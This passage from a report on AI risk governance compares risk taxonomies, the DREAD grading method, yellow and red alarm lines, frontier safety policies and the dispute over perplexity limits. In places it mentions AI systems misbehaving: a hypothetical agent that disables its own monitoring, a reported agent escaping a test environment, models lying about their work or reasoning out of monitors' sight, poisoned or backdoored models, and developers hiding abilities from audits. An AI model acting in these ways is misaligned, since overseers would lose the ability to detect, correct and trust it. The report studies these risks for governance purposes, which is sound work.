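Jia and colleagues sorted the cards into 28 types of risk, in nine categories and two classes. The inherent class has 255 cases and ten types, including invented facts, systematic bias and leaks of personal data. The application class has 268 cases and eighteen types, most of them attacks. The counts include only cases that researchers and reporters thought worth writing up, and not every minor fault, such as an invented date, gets reported, so the near-even split doesn't mean that faults and attacks are equally common. The team describes inherent risks as frequent with low to moderate harm, and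 application risks as rarer but more harmful.

The classes used by Jia and colleagues also differ from TC260's, although the Chinese names are nearly the same. The team counts poisoned training data and backdoors as application risks because an attacker put them there, while TC260 counts both as inherent. Anyone who combines incident counts from the two schemes has to reclassify those cases first. In the team's scheme, weapons knowledge can be either kind of risk. It is an inherent risk if a model reveals restricted defence information unprompted, and an application risk if a user attacks the model by tricking it into doing so.

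Early on, the paper lists mistaken use among the outside causes, but its final definition of an application risk requires clear intent to attack. The nurse with the advertising chatbot had no such intent, so that case would probably count as inherent, under a type for models that take on tasks beyond their ability without indicating this. This classification blames the model for what was partly the nurse's mistake, and a hospital that relied on it might overlook the need to train its staff.

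The cards have no class for secondary risks. They can record effects on jobs, trust and culture, but only as details of an incident. A gradual loss of junior jobs would probably never get a card, because it has no date and can't be attributed to a single system.

Three outside specialists then tried the scheme on seven AI applications. Jia and colleagues report that it covered more than 85 per cent of the risks and sorted more than 87 per cent correctly. These percentages look doubtful because they may be misreported measures of agreement between the specialists. In the paper's table of results, the scheme scores 4.2 out of 5 for coverage and 4.3 for correct sorting, while the figures 0.85 and 0.87 measure agreement.

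### From five scores to a grade

For grading, the team adapts DREAD, a method from software security whose name comes from the initials of its five scores. A specialist rates each from 1 to 9. Damage is the severity of the harm, and affected users is how many people it reaches. Reproducibility is how reliably the fault recurs, and exploitability is how little skill it takes to trigger. Discoverability is how easily the fault comes to light. Two formulas combine the scores:

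impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users

likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

The weights come from specialists who compared the scores in pairs. They judged damage one and a half times as important as the number of users, and discoverability half as important as each of the other two parts of likelihood.

An impact above 7 is severe, one above 3 is medium, and anything lower is slight. The same boundaries apply to likelihood, which is frequent above 7, possible above 3, and occasional otherwise. A severe impact gives a high grade if the risk is frequent or possible, and a medium grade if it is occasional. A medium impact gives a medium grade if the risk is frequent or possible, and a low grade if it is occasional. A slight impact always gives a low grade.

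Jia and colleagues demonstrate this on a study in which researchers asked a search engine's chatbot ten questions about each of 50 commonly prescribed drugs. Of the answers that experts assessed, 54 per cent matched the scientific consensus, and 22 per cent could have caused severe harm or death. Jia and colleagues score damage at 9 because people could die, and affected users at 9 because anyone who looks up a medicine online is exposed. They score reproducibility at 7 because the errors recur across many questions, exploitability at 8 because an ordinary question is enough to trigger an error, and discoverability at 6 because spotting the errors takes medical knowledge.

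Impact is therefore 0.6×9 + 0.4×9 = 9, and likelihood is 0.4×7 + 0.4×8 + 0.2×6 = 7.2, so the grade is high. A likelihood of 7.2 is only just in the top band, but the grade would stay high until likelihood fell to 3.

The method works less well for hidden risks. For example, a widely used agent might switch off the monitoring meant to stop it, but only in rare circumstances that nobody has identified. The damage could be as great as in the drug case, but the fault is hard to reproduce or trigger on purpose, and almost impossible to find. The table compares this case with the drug case and two variations.

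| Case | Damage | Affected users | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Discoverability | Impact | Likelihood | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug advice from a search engine | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9.0 | 7.2 | High |
| Hidden fault in a widely used agent | 9 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9.0 | 2.2 | Medium |
| The same fault, but easy to see | 9 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9.0 | 3.8 | High |
| Drug advice in one small hospital | 9 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6.6 | 7.2 | Medium |

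Under DREAD, the agent's fault gets a higher grade when it is easy to see than when it is hidden, all else equal, which is the wrong way round for early warning. DREAD makes sense against an attacker, who has to find a weakness before using it, so a well-hidden weakness is less likely to cause harm. But a fault that arises by itself can cause harm without anyone finding it, and if it is hidden, the people in charge have less chance to stop it. Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis, an older method from manufacturing and aviation, do the opposite and give higher priority to faults that are harder to detect.

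The team's discussion of its grades conflicts with its formulas, and the discussion seems more sensible. The team says that an attack that steals core secrets unnoticed deserves a high grade, and it rates the impact of hallucinations high partly because they are hard to spot. But the impact formula leaves out discoverability, and the likelihood formula gives hidden risks fewer points.

A second problem is that the small hospital's low score for affected users keeps the grade at medium, however often its chatbot gives a lethal dose. With damage at 9, a high grade requires a score above 4 for affected users. The formula might suit a national regulator ranking thousands of systems, but the hospital shouldn't use it to decide whether to worry about its own patients.

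Jia and colleagues argue that specialists should assess catastrophic risks separately and in context, because these risks combine very low probability with extreme impact, complicated causes and deep uncertainty. They also argue that three grades are enough for now because current models run in controlled environments and behave predictably. Keeping catastrophes out of a points system is reasonable, but someone has to notice that a risk is potentially catastrophic before sending it to the specialists, and a medium grade gives no reason to do so. The claim about predictable behaviour is also outdated, since TC260 describes models breaking out of their test environments. A simple fix is to look at damage first and send every risk that scores 9 for damage to separate assessment, whatever its likelihood.

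Under the team's scheme, the requirements for a system would depend on its risk grade. Systems used in medicine and law would have to check answers against an authoritative source in real time. News services would have to give their sources and a level of confidence, while such checks would be optional for creative writing.

### Grading the system instead of the fault

Principle 1.2 of Framework 3.0 calls for grading risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, and for matching countermeasures to the grade. An appendix covers grading principles. SESEC reports that version 2.0 used the same three dimensions and had five levels, from low to extremely serious. According to CNR, version 3.0 puts more emphasis on grading than its predecessors did.

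All three dimensions describe the system and its surroundings, so an official can assess them before anything goes wrong, even while faults are still hidden. An agent that controls part of a power grid, makes decisions without asking and serves a whole region belongs near the top of the scale whether or not anybody has found a fault in it.

The weakness is that every fault in the same system gets the same grade. In the grid agent, a wrong date format would get the same grade as a disabled circuit breaker. The two approaches therefore work best together. The system's grade can determine how hard people look for faults, and scores like the team's can help them decide which to fix first. The official also has to weigh a small but very capable system against a simple one with millions of users, and Principle 1.2 gives no rule for that. Sheehan and Singer found the grading in version 2.0 "relatively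 high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and noted that it was meant for sector regulators to adapt. A health regulator, for example, would have to decide what counts as a considerable risk for a dosing tool.

TC260 released a more detailed draft national standard on 15 July 2026, according to China Briefing, a business advisory publication. A company would first classify its application by scenario, task and capability, with tasks such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously. It would then assess each risk's probability and severity and assign it one of five levels. The highest level assigned to any risk becomes the overall level, so an application with ninety low risks and one major risk is graded major, whereas averaging would hide the major risk. But because the draft brings probability back into the grading, an assessor who takes an absence of incidents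 as proof of safety can still underrate a hidden fault.

Such standards are usually voluntary, though China Briefing expects regulators and state buyers to treat this one as a benchmark. China Briefing gives the comment deadline as 13 September 2027, fourteen months after the release. The year may be a mistake, since 13 September 2026 would make the comment period exactly sixty days.

None of this suits secondary risks very well. "Exploitability", for example, doesn't apply when the harm is a slow loss of jobs. Li, Qi and Fang, in *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, borrow a more promising approach from ecology, where the danger of a pollutant depends on its source, who is exposed to it and its effects. They consider how faithful a system's output is, how far the system has spread into infrastructure and how readily users believe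 it, and how well the authorities can respond. In a trial on clinical assistance, they pointed to "informal penetration", presumably meaning doctors' use of chatbots their hospital never approved. Including the authorities' capacity is a good idea, because a risk deserves a higher grade if nobody can respond to it.

### Sorting by cause, by type of failure or by proof

Slattery and colleagues describe each risk by three separate factors rather than assigning it to a class like TC260's. They record whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the result is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Weapons knowledge would be recorded as human, intentional and after deployment. The lending model is harder to classify because both the bank's choice of data and the model's decisions contribute to the risk. A second taxonomy sorts risks by type of harm into seven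 areas, such as misinformation and discrimination.

The database is useful for checking whether a list of risks has gaps. Slattery and colleagues found that only 7 per cent of the frameworks they reviewed mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and only 3 per cent mention the welfare of AI systems. A company could check its own risk register against the database in the same way. The timing label also helps with early warning, because the developer has a chance to catch a risk that occurs before deployment. But the two taxonomies contain no grades, so the company can't use them to decide which risks to address first.

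The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These correspond roughly to application, inherent and secondary risks. The report counts loss of control as a malfunction, which is tidier than spreading it over three classes as TC260 does. However, careless use by well-meaning people does not clearly fit any of the groups. The grouping is probably best for explaining the subject to a minister, because it is quick to understand.

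*A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory* takes a more unusual approach, grading a risk by whether anyone can prove safety in advance, regardless of the risk's cause. In mathematical logic, a question is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the right yes-or-no answer. At level R1, safety is decidable, so engineers can prove it beforehand. At R2, a procedure will eventually find a violation if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't. At R3, no procedure is guaranteed to find a violation even if there is one.

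A company's payment agent can illustrate all three. If a few lines of code in the payment tool reject any amount above £10,000, an engineer can prove from those lines that no larger payment will get through, which is R1. Whether an agent that runs indefinitely will ever delete a customer's file is an R2 question, because the logs will show a deletion if it happens, but a year without one doesn't prove that none will happen later. Whether the agent will ever hand control back to its operator is an R3 question. If it never does, the operator can't confirm that by waiting, because the agent might just be slow.

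Engineers can sometimes move a risk to an easier level by changing the rule. For example, if an agent must hand back control within ten minutes, anyone with a clock can detect a violation. According to the paper, every safety problem that engineering can solve belongs at R1, and the risks of current AI have not yet reached R3. The paper still calls for an urgent shift from proving safety in advance to controlling systems while they run, through isolation, human approval, limited permissions and the ability to undo changes, with a "civilization-level kill-switch" as a last resort.

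These levels help in choosing between testing before release and supervision afterwards. They are a poor guide to urgency, since an R2 risk may be trivial and an R1 risk deadly. A risk can also be decidable in principle but impossible to test for exhaustively in practice. Language models read text in fragments called tokens. If a model recognises 50,000 tokens and accepts prompts of exactly 1,000, the number of possible prompts is finite, so a tester could in principle try them all, but that number has about 4,700 digits.

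### Several labels for one risk

There is good evidence that most harms have causes in more than one class. Slattery and colleagues allowed only one answer to each of their questions about cause, and for 21 per cent of the risks they coded, they had to answer "other" when asked who causes the risk. They concede that many risks arise from human decisions and AI behaviour together. The theft from the eleven councils needed a poisoned model, firms that were slow to correct it, and a fraudster. A critic could therefore call the choice of any single class arbitrary.

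The objection is weaker if one risk can carry several labels. The theft can have a single record, with an inherent label for the developer, who could have checked the training data, and an application label for the councils, which could have held changes of bank details for approval. The record should also have a secondary label, because the loss of public trust shows up in different figures from the theft, and other councils can do something about it.

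If labels are added too freely, almost every record will have all three, and the labels will stop being informative. A sensible rule is to add a label only when it leads to a different warning sign or a different person who can act. To avoid counting an event twice, the record keeper can count it under the class of the earliest cause that somebody could have changed. One person should be responsible for the whole record.

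The labels also need revision as circumstances change. A biased lending model has only the inherent label while one bank uses it. It also gains a secondary label when enough other banks buy it, though at first only the vendor may know that they have.

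## Choosing warning signs and setting alarm levels

A label such as "inherent" shows roughly where trouble will start, but somebody still has to decide what to count. In the example of the planted web pages, the best warning sign was the number of firms still running the defective model, because the developer could count them before any council lost money. That number is also fairly hard to fake if the developer tests each product with a harmless prompt containing the string instead of relying on the firms' own reports. The response is also obvious, since a council supplied by one of these firms can switch off its invoice agent the same day.

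Many things that are easy to count make poor indicators. Complaints from unpaid suppliers are reliable, but they arrive after the theft. Scores on a published safety test change early enough to give warning, but a developer can train a model on the questions, which raises the score without making the model safer. The share of employees who have finished a course on AI safety is easy to record, but nobody would shut down an AI system because that share fell from 90 to 80 per cent.

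Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for every systemic risk they identify, and explain how these guide their decisions to accept a risk (quoted in Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, 2025). Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also want quantitative metrics and clearly defined thresholds, because they find that AI companies' current approaches often lack the rigour of other high-risk industries.

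METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it when it has a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer must be able to protect its weights from most thieves. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these measures may not be enough, but an employee who reads the test result can tell whether the model has reached the threshold and what the company has to do next.

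### Yellow and red lines

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI published a scheme with two alarm levels for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). They analyse each danger by the environment in which the model runs, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. According to the laboratory's page on the scheme, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the threat comes from malicious outsiders in cases of misuse and from the model itself in cases of loss of control.

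When a criminal gang uses an AI model to break into a power company, the capability is the model's skill at exploiting security flaws, the threat source is the gang, and the environment is a service that gives anonymous customers a model with internet access. A developer can track these through, respectively, the model's score on hacking exercises, the number of suspicious requests, and the number of anonymous accounts with internet access. A developer who tracks only the score won't notice the danger growing if the sales department stops checking who its customers are.

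The two lines create three zones. In the green zone, below the yellow line, the developer can release the model routinely while continuing to monitor it. In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen the safeguards and control the release, for instance by admitting only approved customers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the work.

It is harder to say exactly where a red line lies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the scheme's red line for biology, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Taken literally, that wording would cover a good microbiology textbook. Testers use sets of biology questions, such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, and someone has to choose the score that counts as crossing the line. A high score might mean only that the model knows what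 a graduate student knows. Zhang and colleagues also recommend human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with the model and what they can do with other available tools. These studies take longer than a set of questions, but they measure the danger much more directly.

The laboratory has since issued an incremental update, version 1.5. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reassesses five of the seven areas covered by the original tests: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. It does not reassess biological and chemical risks or collusion between models.

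Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), which the company has since replaced, has a yellow line called an "alert threshold". A model that crosses it may reach a dangerous level of capability before the company next runs its tests. This definition is useful because it ties the gap between the threshold and the dangerous level to the speed of progress and the frequency of testing. Google DeepMind says it may test more often, or move the threshold, if faster progress makes its "safety buffer" too small.

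### Frontier safety policies in China's emergency system

Google DeepMind's document is a frontier safety policy, a developer's published commitment to take specified measures when a model reaches specified dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of them. Zhang and colleagues trace the general form to the analyst Holden Karnofsky, who called it an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place. This form is attractive partly because people who disagree about when models will have X can still agree on Y.

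Zhang and colleagues argue that these policies would fit into a system China already has. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

Officials already use this sequence for earthquakes and epidemics, and TC260 adopted it for generative AI in its September 2025 guidelines. A frontier safety policy covers the first phase by setting thresholds and safeguards in advance, and the second by committing the developer to regularly test for dangerous capabilities. Zhang and colleagues compare their proposal to building codes that prevent fires rather than to fire escapes.

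Zhang and colleagues would enforce the policies through the existing registration of AI services. Under a Chinese standard from April 2025, a provider must keep records of its training data and a monitoring plan, and its model must pass an assessment covering 31 risks. They would add a frontier safety policy to the records and tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment. They point out that TC260 considered something similar in a February 2024 draft of the standard, in which it told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons.

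This proposal is practical because it needs no new agency. But registration applies to services for the public, so it presumably wouldn't cover a model that a company used only for its own research. That is a serious gap if companies keep their most capable models internal for months before anyone else hears of them.

Zhang and colleagues also expect thresholds to trigger planned safeguards "automatically", which would spare a company from improvising in a crisis. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 is less automatic. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff first assess how close it is to the dangerous level, then draw up a response plan, which a company council reviews. These steps are reasonable because the alarm may be false, but they take time, and the company has to allow for that time when it sets the threshold.

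Voluntary policies have a mixed record. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risks. Zhang and colleagues count eight that have not published a safety framework, including all three Chinese signatories they name. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate, arguing that one company can't solve a collective problem. METR's policy director worried that without "binary thresholds" the risk could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Zhang and colleagues argue that this record is a reason to put the policies into law. They concede that even a legal duty would help mainly with dangers that people have foreseen and can measure, and that companies that audit themselves may under-report.

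### Rare dangers and false alarms

Some indicators come from tests of a model, and others from watching how people use it. Dangerous use is rare, so even a very accurate detector for it produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, 10 of them dangerous. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is true. At ten minutes per alert, staff would need about 168 hours to review one day's alerts.

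The provider then adds a second check for the flagged sessions only. It catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Stage | True alerts | False alerts | Dangerous sessions missed | Chance that an alert is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 9 | about 1,000 | 1 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | about 8 | about 10 | about 2 | 45% |

Staff now have about 18 alerts to read, which takes three hours. The price is one more missed session a day, roughly.

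The calculation optimistically assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. If both are language models trained on similar text, they may well both flag a toxicology student's homework. If the second check passed on half of the first detector's false alerts instead of 1 per cent, staff would receive about 500 false alerts a day. A provider can measure this overlap by having people label a sample of flagged sessions and counting how many both checks got wrong.

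The total number of alerts is also a poor indicator of danger. If dangerous sessions doubled from 10 to 20, the first detector's daily total would rise from 1,009 to 1,018, and nobody would notice, because chance moves a total of that size by about 30 from day to day. After the second check, the total would rise from about 18 to about 26. A single day's increase could still be chance, but a week of such totals would be convincing evidence of a real rise.

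### Lead time and the gap between the lines

The second example is about how far below the red line to put the yellow one. Suppose an index of AI capability rises 14 points a year, and the yellow line is 10 points below the red. The index would take 10 ÷ 14 of a year, or about 8.6 months, to rise from yellow to red.

The developer can't use all of that time to prepare. If it needs a month and a half to confirm the result with fuller tests, a month to decide what to do, and four months to build and check better safeguards, the total is 6.5 months, which leaves about two months to spare.

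But progress isn't always smooth. A new training method might raise the index by 5 points at once, normally 4.3 months' progress. If the jump comes just as the index reaches the yellow line, the developer has only 4.3 months left for 6.5 months of work, and the model crosses the red line about two months before the safeguards are ready.

There may be a further delay at the start. If the developer measures the index every three months, it can cross the yellow line the day after a test and stay there unnoticed until the next one. A safer way to set the gap is to add everything up:

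gap = monthly rise × (months between tests + testing + decision + repair) + largest plausible jump

In the example, the monthly rise is 14 ÷ 12, or about 1.17 points, and the delays total 9.5 months. The gap should therefore be 1.17 × 9.5 + 5, or about 16 points instead of 10.

If the gap is so wide that every new model crosses the yellow line, staff will stop taking the line seriously. Testing more often is usually a better solution than lowering the line. In METR's template, the developer runs quick tests at each doubling of effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. It also tests after each later phase of training and before giving the model new tools. Capabilities are most likely to jump at these points, so testing then should catch more than testing at fixed intervals of time.

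### The cost of a false alarm

How sure does anyone need to be before acting? A simple rule compares the cost of a false alarm, C, with the loss from a missed danger, L. If the danger is real with probability p, a team that acts wastes C with probability 1 − p, and a team that doesn't act loses L with probability p. Acting is cheaper on average when (1 − p) × C is less than p × L. Rearranged, this means acting when

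p > C ÷ (C + L)

The rule assumes that acting prevents the loss, and that the only wasted expense is on false alarms.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that a dangerous session at the provider with a million sessions causes £1 million of damage if nobody intervenes. Pausing a session for a few minutes while the second check runs costs £50 if the customer is innocent. The provider should therefore pause any session with more than about a 0.005 per cent chance of being dangerous. Closing the account and calling the police would harm an innocent customer much more. If doing that to an innocent customer costs £50,000, the provider should do it only when the chance of danger is above 4.8 per cent.

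An alert from the first detector has a 0.9 per cent chance of being true, which is enough to justify a pause but not a call to the police. If the alert survives the second check, the chance rises to 45 per cent, which is enough to justify both. The same reasoning supports having a yellow line as well as a red one, so that less disruptive precautions can start on weak evidence while more disruptive ones wait for better evidence.

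The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the provider would bear only £100,000 of the £1 million, it would do best for itself by closing accounts only when an alert has more than a 33 per cent chance of being true. It would ignore an alert with a 20 per cent chance, although society would be better off if it acted. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) points out that discussions of risk management tend to focus on one company at a time, while society accepts the risk from all of them together. If ten companies each run an independent 1 per cent risk of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6 per cent.

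C should include the benefits people lose while a useful model is unavailable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks these benefits may sometimes outweigh an increase in risk, but that nobody can yet estimate them well enough to compare the two.

The rule is of little use for the worst dangers. If a disaster would cost £1 trillion and a delay costs £100 million, the developer should delay whenever the probability of disaster exceeds about 0.01 per cent. But nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe is 0.005 or 0.05 per cent. A more workable approach is to name a dangerous capability in advance and ask for evidence that the model lacks it. Anthropic did roughly this in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to a new model because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold.

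### The dispute over perplexity

In late November 2026 the leading American developers began to argue in public about which measure a common limit should use. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures with the proposal.

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for success. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage, and a lower score is better. To calculate it, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in a test passage. The average of these numbers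 is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter every time has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing between four equally likely tokens.

Pachocki uses perplexity because he thinks most surprising new abilities come from better prediction, so it might give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2. Pachocki doesn't know what the abilities will be, and he expects the main methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse at the same time. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit and cross it only after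 reaching a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea by proposing a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They also said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had hurt it competitively. That explains why they want rules that bind their rivals too. But their proposal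 doesn't yet set an alarm level for this indicator, because they didn't say where the first limit should be. They also didn't say who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Anthropic replied on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers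 to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own problems in making models behave as intended.

Pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability, as OpenAI's models show. Lorica compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model trained with much more reinforcement learning. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An alarm based on perplexity alone would not have gone off during nearly all of that period, even though models that reason at length before answering arrived in that time.

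In the later part of the graph, Mowshowitz notes a large improvement in pretraining from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. If this continues, perplexity could be a better indicator of the next few years than of the last few. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

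Developers could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model trained never to write the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test passage a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite and it would look incapable. Any auditor would spot this trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and some changes to training would be hard to classify as cheating or honest engineering. They want auditors who can read the training code and data, and can train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer has hidden.

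Even honest developers can get figures that aren't comparable, because they cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one developer cuts the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 195, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.67, and the second model seems to have already passed through Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would give both the same score, so the problem is fairly easy to fix. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could readily make a shared test set.

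A limit on perplexity could also create what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Developers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using in larger models. A company could then catch up very quickly if the limit were relaxed or if it broke the limit, and a thief could steal the unused methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because they think a delay is worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good, and because a flawed standard can be amended. They would prefer to limit progress in training methods as well.

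Using perplexity as a yellow line resolves much of the disagreement. It can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, and a sharp fall is a good reason to test the finished model more thoroughly. It makes a poor red line because a given value doesn't correspond to any particular danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki himself lists detachment from practical tests among the measure's weaknesses. He proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan's objections apply mainly to using perplexity alone.

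### A fixed waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that legislation should, among other measures, require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A required wait before a model begins work on its successor would be much harder to game than a test score. It would also partly address the shrinking intervals between models, because a safety team that needs six weeks to test a model would finish before work on the successor began, however fast the developer could otherwise go. In the lead-time example, though, testing and a decision take two and a half months, so a 60-day wait would be too short even for these steps. A 90-day wait would cover them but not the four months of repairs, so the wait would have to be extendable if the tests found a problem.

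A waiting period before deploying "much stronger" models still requires measurement, because somebody has to decide which models qualify. A developer could release a series of small improvements and argue that none of them does. One remedy is to compare each new model with the last one that went through a wait, so that small steps add up. Larsen and colleagues note that delays in deployment create an overhang of their own, since a stronger model already exists during the wait.

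### Secondary risks without an agreed red line

None of these thresholds concerns jobs, schools or public trust. The EU code singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a meeting at which 76 experts from 16 countries tried to identify unacceptable risks. It grew out of a campaign for enforceable red lines around AI "applications, capabilities and behaviors", and a gradual fall in the hiring of school leavers is not any of these.

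A critic can object that alarm levels for secondary risks would be arbitrary. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help make a nerve agent, but people disagree about how many lost junior jobs are acceptable in a country. This is partly because the firms that stop hiring may also be lowering their prices, and the people who gain are different from the people who lose. Even if people agreed on a number, it would be hard to show that AI caused the losses.

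The objection is a good one against red lines but a weaker one against yellow lines. Central banking offers a precedent. The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2 per cent, and if inflation is more than a percentage point above or below it, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the Bank will do. The difference between 2.9 and 3.1 per cent matters little in itself, but the threshold is useful because it is public and a named person has to respond when inflation crosses it.

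A labour ministry could do something similar. For example, the minister might have to publish an explanation and a plan whenever the number of school leavers starting office jobs falls 10 per cent further than the number starting jobs that AI has barely affected. This comparison would only partly remove the effect of a recession, because recessions hit some trades harder than others. The warning would still come late, and publishing a plan would not in itself create jobs. But the minister would have to look into the cause while the gap was still at 10 per cent.

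Some secondary risks have a physical limit. If a region's grid has 500 megawatts to spare, the red line for new computing centres is 500 megawatts, and the grid operator could set the yellow line at 300 megawatts of applications, leaving time to build a power line or turn projects away. For jobs and schools, the limit is a political choice. A parliament has a better claim to set it than a technical committee such as TC260, because the people who would lose their jobs can vote for members who would change it.

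## Monitoring the model

A developer can look for inherent risks in the model itself, and can start before the model exists, while a labour ministry has to wait for economic data. The work has four stages: forecasts before training, tests during training, tests before release, and monitoring of agents as they carry out tasks. Earlier evidence leaves more time to act but is weaker. A forecast may come months ahead and be wrong, whereas a log showing that an agent opened a forbidden file is strong evidence but is available only after the agent has opened it.

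### Forecasts before training

Before a large training run, the developer knows roughly how much computing power the run will use and can estimate the new model's capabilities from earlier models. These estimates rely on scaling laws, the fairly regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has described using scaling laws to choose which systems to track. It concedes that this method could miss other dangerous systems. For instance, a new training method can make a model much more capable than one would expect from the computing power used.

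Forecasts based on scaling laws can give warning of a model's abilities. If the next model will probably be very good at finding security flaws, the developer can strengthen the protection of its weights before they are worth stealing. Scaling laws are much less useful for predicting behavior. Two models pretrained with the same amount of computing power can differ in how often they lie about their work, because that depends heavily on how the developer trains them after pretraining.

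A forecast of the next model's perplexity may also show how hard the model will be to supervise. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can later do more work without writing out their reasoning, and asks every frontier developer to publish the relationship between perplexity and this ability, as OpenAI has done. A developer that expects a large fall in perplexity would then know, before the expensive part of training begins, that it should rely less on reading the model's reasoning.

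### Tests during training

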